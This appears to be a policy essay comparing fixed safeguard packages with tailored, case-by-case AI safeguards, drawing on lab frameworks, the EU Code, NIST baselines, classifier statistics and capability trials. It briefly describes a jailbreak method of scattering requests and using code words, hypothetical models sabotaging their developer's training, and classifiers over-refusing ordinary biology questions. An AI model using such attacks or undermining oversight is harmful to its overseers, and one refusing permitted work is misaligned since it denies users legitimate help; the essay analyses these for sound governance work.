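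The recommended levels are not strict minimums, because Google DeepMind may accept less if it otherwise judges the security adequate or decides that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks. According to the newsletter's review, the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". The company's disclosure rules support that criticism. It aims to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it states no such aim for cases where it has decided that a lower security level is enough.

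### The EU Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This trigger is easy to check, but it is crude because a developer can improve a model's abilities without much more training.

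Within that group, developers set many of their own triggers. They must consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each risk, they define measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's abilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may go ahead only if it is.

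The Code's security rules are closer to a default package. The developer sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, and an appendix lists measures to adopt. A developer may replace a listed measure if its circumstances differ and the alternative achieves the same objective. Developers therefore keep much of the freedom they have under their own frameworks, but they must justify each substitution in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models.

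The companies now work under both kinds of document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and Californian law. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

| | Trigger | Required protection | Power to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | **High:** a list of security practices, and safeguards against misuse or misalignment for some abilities. **Critical:** a halt until the company has specified safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate decides after internal advice; the board can reverse the decision |
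| **Google DeepMind** | A tracked or critical level of ability | Deployment safeguards that make the residual risk acceptable; at critical levels, also a safety case and a recommended security level | An internal body accepts the residual risk; the company may judge lower security adequate |
| **EU Code** | Training above 10²⁵ calculations brings a model into scope; the developer's own risk tiers guide decisions after that | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable, and a list of security measures | The developer may substitute equivalent security measures but must justify this to the AI Office |

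OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for weaker safeguards in some cases where a competitor's model is already available with less protection.

All three schemes are most specific about security and least specific about misuse, partly because computer security is an older field. Multi-factor authentication protects a model's weights much as it does a bank's records, so developers can borrow measures that other industries have already tested. They have no comparable experience to draw on for jailbreaks.

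### NIST's baselines and recorded departures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a mature scheme for the computer systems of federal agencies. NIST has put together three default packages of security controls, called baselines, from a large catalogue. The low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370, counting additions that strengthen a basic control.

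An agency first asks how much harm would follow if outsiders read the system's information, if somebody altered it, or if the system stopped working. It rates each harm as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating determines the baseline. Suppose an agency publishes flood warnings on a website. The warnings are public, so it would hardly matter if outsiders read them. A short interruption might do limited harm because radio stations carry the same warnings. But a false warning could send people onto a flooded road, so the agency rates alteration as moderate and the whole system starts from the moderate baseline.

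The starting point thus depends on the severity of harm and not on its likelihood. In this respect it resembles a biosafety risk group, though NIST expects agencies to adjust the package afterwards. It calls this tailoring, and an agency can do it in several ways:

- **Filling in values.** Every baseline requires a limit on failed attempts to log in, but the agency decides how many attempts to allow and over what period.
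- **Removing what does not apply.** A system without wireless connections doesn't need the controls for wireless access.
- **Substituting another control.** The moderate baseline requires agencies to divide sensitive duties among several people. An office with only two administrators may be unable to do this, so it could keep more detailed logs and have somebody elsewhere review them.
- **Adding controls.** An agency that faces unusually capable attackers can go beyond its baseline.

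The agency records these decisions and the reasons for them in the system's security plan. It is not supposed to drop a control merely for convenience. If it substitutes one control for another, it has to explain why the original was unsuitable and how the replacement gives equivalent protection. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. Federal law also requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year.

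Under this scheme, as under the EU's Code, anyone who wants to do something different has to start from the list and explain the difference. Under a pure safety argument, the developer starts from its own account of the danger, so an omission may be hard to see.

### Whether recorded departures are enough

Critics can argue that mixed schemes combine the faults of both approaches. The thresholds are still arbitrary, because no natural boundary separates a High model from one that just misses, and the safeguard standards are still vague, because the people in charge decide what "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimize" mean. A company could then cite the threshold to look strict but fall back on its own judgement when it wants to proceed.

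Supporters can reply that recorded departures are open to review. Suppose a baseline has 300 controls and a developer departs from 12. A reviewer still has to check that the other 288 work, but that is largely routine, and the developer has identified the 12 places where it used judgement. If the developer had instead written a free-standing argument, the reviewer would have to think of the controls the argument might have left out.

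Records can also make the levels less arbitrary over time. If 40 agencies replace the same control, NIST has good reason to suspect that the control is badly designed. Similarly, if hundreds of laboratories gave similar reasons for doing a certain test at a lower level, there would be good reason to suspect that the test's assigned level is too high. Regulators would have much less of this evidence for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, but if even three rejected the same measure for the same reason, a regulator would have some reason to question it.

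The reply is convincing where the default is specific enough to make a departure obvious. If two people must approve each change, a company that lets one person approve it has clearly departed from the rule. OpenAI also requires itself to adopt "a layered security strategy". A company could weaken several layers and still fit that description, so it would have no departure to record. Misuse safeguards have hardly any default list, so a reviewer must again judge the whole argument.

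Somebody must also have the power to act on the record. In November 2014 the inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' files, reported that 11 of the 21 computer systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one. The agency kept them running, and in 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen records from background investigations of 21.5 million people. The missing authorisations did not cause the breach, and valid ones might not have prevented it. But the inspector general had reported a serious weakness in how the agency accepted risk and could not make it shut down any of the systems.

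Another gap in the AI frameworks is that a company can change the trigger instead of departing from the safeguards. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since early tests are often too easy. But a similar model might then set off no alert, and the company would have no missing safeguard to explain. A mixed scheme therefore needs to treat a change to a trigger as a departure too, and record the old and new thresholds, the model that prompted the change and the reason for it.

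## Whether tailored safeguards fit the danger better

A developer usually wants to depart from a standard package because some of the controls don't suit its model. Laboratories similarly complained about paying for buildings their tests did not need. With AI, poorly suited controls mostly lead to refusals of legitimate requests and extra computing, and they may also leave some dangers unaddressed.

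### Two invented models

Suppose a company has two models. Anyone can use Model A, which gives serious help with biological weapons but works poorly on its own and loses track of any task longer than a few minutes. Only the company's staff can use Model B. It gives no useful help with weapons, but it can work unsupervised for days, writing and running code on the company's systems. The main danger from Model A is that a customer will misuse it, or that a thief will copy it and strip out its safeguards, while the main danger from Model B is that it will do harm nobody asked for, such as tampering with the training of its successor.

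Under a fixed package, the company puts both models on level 3 of a single scale because each is very dangerous in one respect. The invented package has four controls, loosely based on the plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic published in October 2024. Classifiers block questions about weapons, and staff monitor conversations for jailbreaks and quickly fix the weaknesses they exploit. Two people must approve any access to the weights. Decoy copies of the weights raise an alarm if an intruder touches them.

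Under threshold-specific safeguards, the company has a separate list of controls for each danger. The weapons list contains the same four. The autonomy list includes the two that protect the weights, along with limits on the systems a model can reach, human review of its code and monitoring of its actions.

A company that has to make a safety argument starts without a list. For Model A, it must show that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For Model B, it must show that the model will not carry out serious sabotage. The last column gives the controls a competent team would probably choose.

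| Control | Fixed package | Threshold-specific lists | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against weapons questions | A and B | A | A |
| Monitoring for jailbreaks, with quick repairs | A and B | A | A |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | A and B | A and B | A, and probably B |
| Decoy weights | A and B | A and B | Optional for both |
| Limits on the systems the model can reach | Neither | B | B |
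| Human review of the model's code | Neither | B | B |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Neither | B | B |
| **Wasted** | Classifiers and jailbreak monitoring on B | Perhaps the decoys for B | Little, if the argument is sound |
| **Missing** | All protection against B's own actions | Any rule to stop B using A | Whatever the staff overlook |

The fixed package suits Model A because it was designed with weapons in mind. On Model B, the classifiers screen for questions that the staff don't ask and the model could not answer well. This is wasteful, but the package's omissions matter more. The company could truthfully report meeting every level 3 requirement while Model B worked unsupervised on its training code.

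The company could add the three missing controls to the package. But it would then have to restrict and monitor Model A as an independent agent, although Model A can barely act independently. Each newly recognised danger would add more controls for every model at that level.

Separate lists avoid most of this waste, but they can leave a gap. If researchers keep a copy of Model A without its classifiers on the same systems where Model B works, Model B could query it and combine Model A's knowledge of weapons with its own ability to carry out long projects. Neither list requires staff to keep the models apart, because neither model has both abilities. A good safety argument would cover this risk, since it has to consider what Model B can access, but a poor one might omit it, and reviewers would have no checklist item to alert them to the omission.

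A separate list can also contain the wrong controls. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that the dangers at its lower threshold for AI research came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside and generally did not depend on stolen weights. Yet its policy still required ASL-3 security at that threshold.

### Whether dangers rise together

A single scale works well if models that are more dangerous in one way are usually more dangerous in the others. Suppose a company grades two dangers from 1 to 3 and has three packages of safeguards, one for each level. Of the nine possible combinations of grades, the packages exactly fit only the three in which both grades are the same. If the higher grade sets the level, as in NIST's scheme, models with the other six combinations get more protection than they need against one of the dangers. With three dangers, the packages exactly fit only three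 of 27 combinations.

This arithmetic exaggerates the problem because Model A and Model B are extreme cases. General improvements in AI tend to raise several abilities at once. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model could work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. Fable 5 also outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A model that is strong at everything needs most of the controls, so a single top level would suit it fairly well.

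Still, a model's dangers don't all increase together, so they are hard to express as one number. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports tests of Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. It had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model the company had released. It was also better at biology than its predecessor, but not by enough to reach the next threshold for weapons. Its conduct had mostly improved, and it was much less likely to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task.

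Differences between users may now matter more than differences between models. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which is open only to vetted organisations. A scheme that assigned safeguards by model alone would have to treat the two products identically, either denying security researchers the abilities they need or giving those abilities to everyone.

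### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to meet its ASL-3 deployment requirement. The classifiers' training examples come from a constitution, a set of written rules about what content to allow or block.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype that resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They then described harmless content in more detail, adjusted the settings and used a smaller model as the filter. On automated tests of chemical weapons questions, the improved system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic says was not statistically significant. It increased the computation needed to produce the model's answers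 by 23.7%.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needed far less extra computing. A simple probe checks every conversation by reading the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%.

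Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points measured in the earlier study. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a previous-generation system themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop only about a third. The saving in computing is much clearer. A company that spends $100 million a year running a model would pay about $24 million extra for the first version and about $1 million for the second.

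These savings weaken the case against packages. Putting weapons classifiers on Model B would use 1% more computing, a fairly small waste that a company might accept to keep its rules simple.

But the low refusal rate depended on blocking a narrow range of content. By June 2026, Anthropic was "no longer certain" that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at practical science. It therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all the topics they covered, including cybersecurity. That figure counts sessions while the earlier one counts queries, so they are not directly comparable.

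The average also hides who bears the cost. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a more detailed picture, although it was small and recorded the classifier at only one moment. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 exam questions that Opus 4.8 answered without difficulty:

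| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. A biology teacher would have found the model nearly useless, even though a philosophy student would have noticed nothing wrong with it.

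A very low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a system refuses 500 of a million queries, or 0.05%. If biologists sent 10,000 of those queries and received all of the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of their queries.

Anthropic chose this poor fit deliberately. It says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In August, Anthropic reported that this had reduced biology fallbacks, where a weaker model takes over, by about 85%. In September, it announced changes that would cut interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards by around 60% per session for users of its coding tool. A crude safeguard can therefore be useful until the developer builds a more precise one.

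By the autumn, the safeguards no longer hindered many users much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Professional biologists were still worse off. In August Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for their research, because it passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

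Another poorly judged safeguard affected AI researchers. Fable 5 launched with limits on how it would help develop frontier language models, and users could not see when those limits applied. Critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and the company agreed to make the limits visible.

### Exemptions for vetted scientists

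Even a better classifier will still block some legitimate research, because some of it looks the same as preparation for an attack. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine from it, and they isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop the blood pressure drug captopril. A developer may not be able to tell a user's purpose from the text of a request, so it also needs to know who is asking.

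In 2024, Anthropic proposed to assess a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work before loosening any safeguards. It now runs one verification programme for life scientists and another for cybersecurity teams. The exemptions are tailored, since a biologist who gets looser biology safeguards keeps the cybersecurity ones. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first life scientists, in partnership with the US government, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. By November it had expanded both programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

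Exemptions risk giving access to the wrong people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Scientific credentials are poor evidence of good intentions, so vetting has to examine the project and the organisation too. There seem to be no published figures on how often vetting admits the wrong people or turns away the right ones, which makes it hard to tell whether exemptions are safer than a slightly looser classifier for everyone.

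### Dangers that nobody listed

Tailoring looks better in the comparison of Model A and Model B because the company in that example already knows what is dangerous about each model. A real company may not find out until after release. Suppose a customer discovers that Model A is also very good at breaking into computers. The weapons classifiers would not help, but two-person approval would still make the model harder to steal, and stored records could show who had been using the ability.

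Defenders of fixed packages can fairly argue that staff who choose controls for one known threat may never install broader ones that work whatever the attacker wants. But a fixed package gives this wider protection only if it includes those broader controls. A package made up entirely of biology filters would be no better against hackers than controls tailored to biological threats.

Anthropic's experience with records supports the defenders. Anthropic dropped its 30-day rule for logs, then in June 2026 introduced a similar one for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. It said the data would help it defend against novel attacks, including ones spread across many requests. The original rule had apparently been more useful than Anthropic assumed when it dropped it. Keeping the data also reduced privacy, and after customers complained, Anthropic developed a system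 that stores the data on a customer's own cloud infrastructure.

Distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers, is a similar case. The original ASL-2 package included protection against it. Anthropic removed that protection in October 2024 because models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, though it remained concerned about distillation of more capable ones. By the launch of Fable 5, it had identified large-scale distillation attempts and built classifiers to detect them. Both examples show that a company can drop a general protection for sensible reasons and want it back within two years, though neither shows that the missing rule caused harm.

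Cybersecurity is evidence for both sides. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not include it, although the company assesses cyber risk under a separate compliance framework. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had increased too much for a general release, and gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic thus used case-by-case judgement to deal with a danger that the policy's thresholds had left out. But those thresholds did not require the decision, so a less careful company with the same thresholds could have released the model. OpenAI's judgement failed with the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a rule requiring monitoring on every model would have covered that model.

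The best measurements of a gap between safeguards come from the classifiers. In the older design, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer. Attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking text, then told the model to reply in code words. The first classifier could miss the scattered request, and the second could miss the meaning of the code words because it did not have access to the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks both sides of the conversation. The rate at which testers found serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000.

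That gap was between two controls aimed at the same threat. No one seems to have similarly measured gaps between threats, such as Model B using an unguarded copy of Model A, or compared similar developers when some use fixed safeguards and others use tailored ones. The claim that packages protect against unforeseen dangers therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and a few examples. It is most persuasive for broad controls that impose little burden, such as keeping records for 30 days, and is a weak reason to block nearly all of biology for everyone.

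## Whether risk can be measured well enough to tailor safeguards

In the example of Model A and Model B, the company already knew what each model could do, but real companies have to find out by testing. For case-by-case assessment, they must estimate how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and how much each safeguard would reduce it. For a fixed level, they only have to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. That should be easier, but in 2026 Anthropic had trouble doing it for both biological weapons and AI research.

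### Tests that no longer settle the question

Anthropic says its models know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

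A well-designed test can lose its value once harmless models begin to pass it too. Suppose a company thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass a virology exam 99% of the time. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger to about 95%. If 90% of harmless models pass because all models now know more biology, a pass raises it only to about 52%. A failure would still suggest the model is harmless, but Anthropic's models seldom fail.

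Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards despite the ambiguity, as it did when it activated ASL-3. The ambiguity was a bigger problem for its hope that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It is harder for a company to persuade a competitor to pay for a precaution that may be unnecessary than to adopt that precaution itself.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

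A more direct test is to give people real laboratory work and see whether a model helps them. Anthropic supported what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial (one where people handle biological materials) and found the results ambiguous too. Anthropic doesn't name the trial, but the description fits one by the research group Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

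Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 novices into one group that could use language models and another that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a set of tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow.

| | Language models | Internet only |
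|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents about four people in one group and five in the other, so it is weak evidence about either. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with models making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

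This uncertainty affects both approaches. A team that wants to tailor its safeguards needs to know how much the model helps, and a team with a fixed threshold of "significantly help" needs to know whether the model helps enough to meet it. A much larger trial would narrow the range but take longer, and Anthropic complains that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

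The trial also measured ordinary novices, who may not be the people to worry about. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice, and so create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success doesn't show that a novice could make a virus. But an attack needs only one unusually persistent person, and a trial of 153 volunteers might well include nobody like him.

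### Claude Opus 4.6 and the judgement of staff

For AI research, Anthropic's lower threshold in early 2026 was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. No short exam can test for that, so the company surveyed 16 of its own staff. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's testing, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

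Productivity estimates from people at the same company, using the same model, therefore differed by a factor of more than 20. This helps explain why Anthropic found its assessments of this threshold more subjective than it would have liked. The unanimous answer about replacing a researcher is more reassuring than the productivity figures, but it came from only 16 employees, who had an interest in the answer.

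The February 2026 Risk Report went further and argued that the model, and any less capable one, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not imply that METR believed the risk was high.

More tests have not solved the measurement problem. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR still relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research abilities, and added a few tests of its own. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

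### What counts as doubling the pace of progress

The rewritten policy of February 2026 replaced the comparison with a junior researcher. By version 3.1, Anthropic would meet the new threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated AI progress. The first condition is fairly clear, but Anthropic has had to redefine the second twice.

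| Version | What counts as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Overall abilities improve at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and the trend *could* lead to even greater acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models, and even greater acceleration seems *likely* |

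The threshold's first wording could mean either that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. These differ because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that the threshold refers to how fast AI's abilities improve. In its example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81, because it contains two normal years of growth. Someone who doubled 9 to get 18 would declare the threshold met much too early.

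Version 3.4 dealt with a different problem, which is that doubling the expected rate of progress becomes easier when that rate falls. Suppose a company gained 16 points a year on a progress index in its best years without AI help. Progress has since become harder, so it would now gain only 10 points without AI, but with AI it gains 20. Under version 3.1, the company has doubled the expected rate. Under version 3.4, it would also have to reach 32 points, twice its earlier best, so it falls well short.

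Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to mark when AI starts improving itself at a rapidly increasing pace. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same speed. The reasoning is sensible, but both definitions depend on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

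The evidence that arrived in the autumn put the acceleration almost exactly at the threshold of two. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August had put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures.

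METR's wider study of Anthropic estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A trigger set at twice the earlier rate falls in the middle of that range, so the experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that it already had, while Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by mid-July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

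Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, relying on a provision that counts expected as well as observed acceleration. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the card dealt with one model and the announcement with the company's overall progress.

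A trigger that accepts forecasts can go off in time when one that waits for firm data might go off too late. Benchmark results show how fast research was going when the company built the models, which may be months earlier. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. However, a trigger based on forecasts will be unreliable if they are inaccurate.

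The record doesn't support the suspicion that Anthropic repeatedly redefined its AI research threshold to avoid meeting it. Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet, yet four months later Anthropic declared that it had met it.

### The new wording for novel weapons

The change to the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to defend. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Since then, it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes. The model must let that team do work that, with only the AI of 2023, would have required recruiting one of perhaps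 a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The new wording is more precise. It describes the team and the expert, and it fixes the comparison at 2023 so that the standard doesn't drift as everyone's tools improve. It is also broader in one respect, since it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, not only far worse ones. But its threshold is much higher, because it requires replacing a specialist rather than helping a team.

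The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that in August Anthropic said its models may give significant help to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the possibility of significant help might have been enough to meet the threshold, depending on how destructive the weapons were. Anthropic says the new threshold better tracks the threat it worries about, and this may be true. Still, the company was becoming less able to rule out that its models met the old threshold, and it replaced that threshold with one it could say they did not meet.

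The new question isn't easier to test either. A proper trial would compare teams that had the model with teams that had a world-leading specialist, and such specialists are by definition hard to recruit.

### What risk tables get wrong

In case-by-case assessment, many assessors combine likelihood and severity in a table, as WHO's manual does. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such tables can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, even when the estimates of likelihood and severity are good.

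Suppose likelihood and harm both run from 0 to 1, and an assessor divides each scale into three equal bands. The size of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its harm. In WHO's table, an unlikely event with moderate consequences is a low risk, and a possible event with moderate consequences is a medium risk.

| | Likelihood | Harm | Rating in the table | Likelihood × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
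| First hazard | 0.32 (unlikely) | 0.65 (moderate) | Low | 0.21 |
| Second hazard | 0.35 (possible) | 0.35 (moderate) | Medium | 0.12 |

The first risk is about 70% larger than the second but gets the lower rating. A laboratory that followed WHO's scheme would use only the core requirements for the first risk and probably add heightened measures for the second. The error arises because 0.32 and 0.35 fall in different categories, while 0.35 and 0.65 fall in the same one.

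Cox found that tables perform worst when severe hazards tend to be rare and frequent hazards tend to be mild. In some such cases, a table leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, since users try to bypass filters every day but catastrophes would be rare. The bands are also too wide for rare events. Severe harms with a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance both count as "unlikely" and get a medium rating, although the first is a thousand times more likely.

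More bands would reduce these errors without removing them. An assessor with reliable numbers could multiply them instead of using the table, but people mostly use tables when they lack such numbers. A capability threshold also loses information, because a model just below the line is treated the same as one far below it. But this error arises only at the line, and a company can set the line early to allow for it.

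### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability

If the estimates were good enough, a company could set a limit on risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses this option. With a risk threshold, a company might require that a model not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold, by contrast, concerns only what the model can do.

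Some researchers consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about. A capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. But risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability, because it depends on attackers, safeguards and the rest of society as well as on the model.

To see how the errors add up, suppose an analyst estimates yearly deaths by multiplying four numbers:

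expected deaths = people who would try × chance that the model lets one succeed × chance that the safeguards fail × deaths per attack

If all four numbers were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 81. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the answer would typically be off by a factor of about nine. A capability threshold avoids most of this calculation because it mainly concerns the second number.

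Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. In their view, a company should define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

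Under this compromise, analysts make the difficult risk estimate before a particular model is waiting for release, when there is still time to debate it. The timing doesn't improve the estimate's accuracy. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of nine, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place for everyone who follows it.

### When weak measurement matters most

Weak measurement generally harms tailored safeguards more than fixed ones. A tailored scheme needs several uncertain estimates for each model, while a fixed scheme only needs to determine whether the model crosses a threshold, and can assume it does when the answer is unknown. A case-by-case scheme can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's did in October 2024. But a developer that can't estimate the danger has no good basis for choosing among safeguards, and will probably adopt a standard package.

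How much an imprecise risk estimate matters depends on the price of the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $200 million of expected harm if a model had a certain dangerous ability, and none if it didn't. If testers can say only that the probability of the ability is between 10% and 60%, the safeguard is worth between $20 million and $120 million.

| Cost of the safeguard | Worth adopting at 10%? | Worth adopting at 60%? |
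|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Yes | Yes |
| $60 million | No | Yes |
| $150 million | No | No |

Better tests would change the decision only in the middle row. When a safeguard imposes little burden, the company should adopt it, and a fixed rule with an early trigger avoids arguments over each case. Examples include keeping logs and using weapons classifiers that add 1% to computing, provided the classifiers don't block too much legitimate work. The larger the possible harm, the more safeguards belong in the top row.

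Weak measurement is a serious problem for fixed levels when the required response is very expensive, such as a long pause or security against hostile states. A company with a borderline result then has strong reasons to dispute the result or rewrite the threshold, because a false alarm would cost it a great deal. Case-by-case assessment has the same problem, because a borderline result gives the company just as much room to argue that the risk is acceptable.

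Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes possible measures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee its actions. For example, the company could be required to start extra monitoring once AI's share of research passed a preset figure, without first establishing whether progress had doubled. That share would be a crude proxy for danger, but the company could measure it in time to act.

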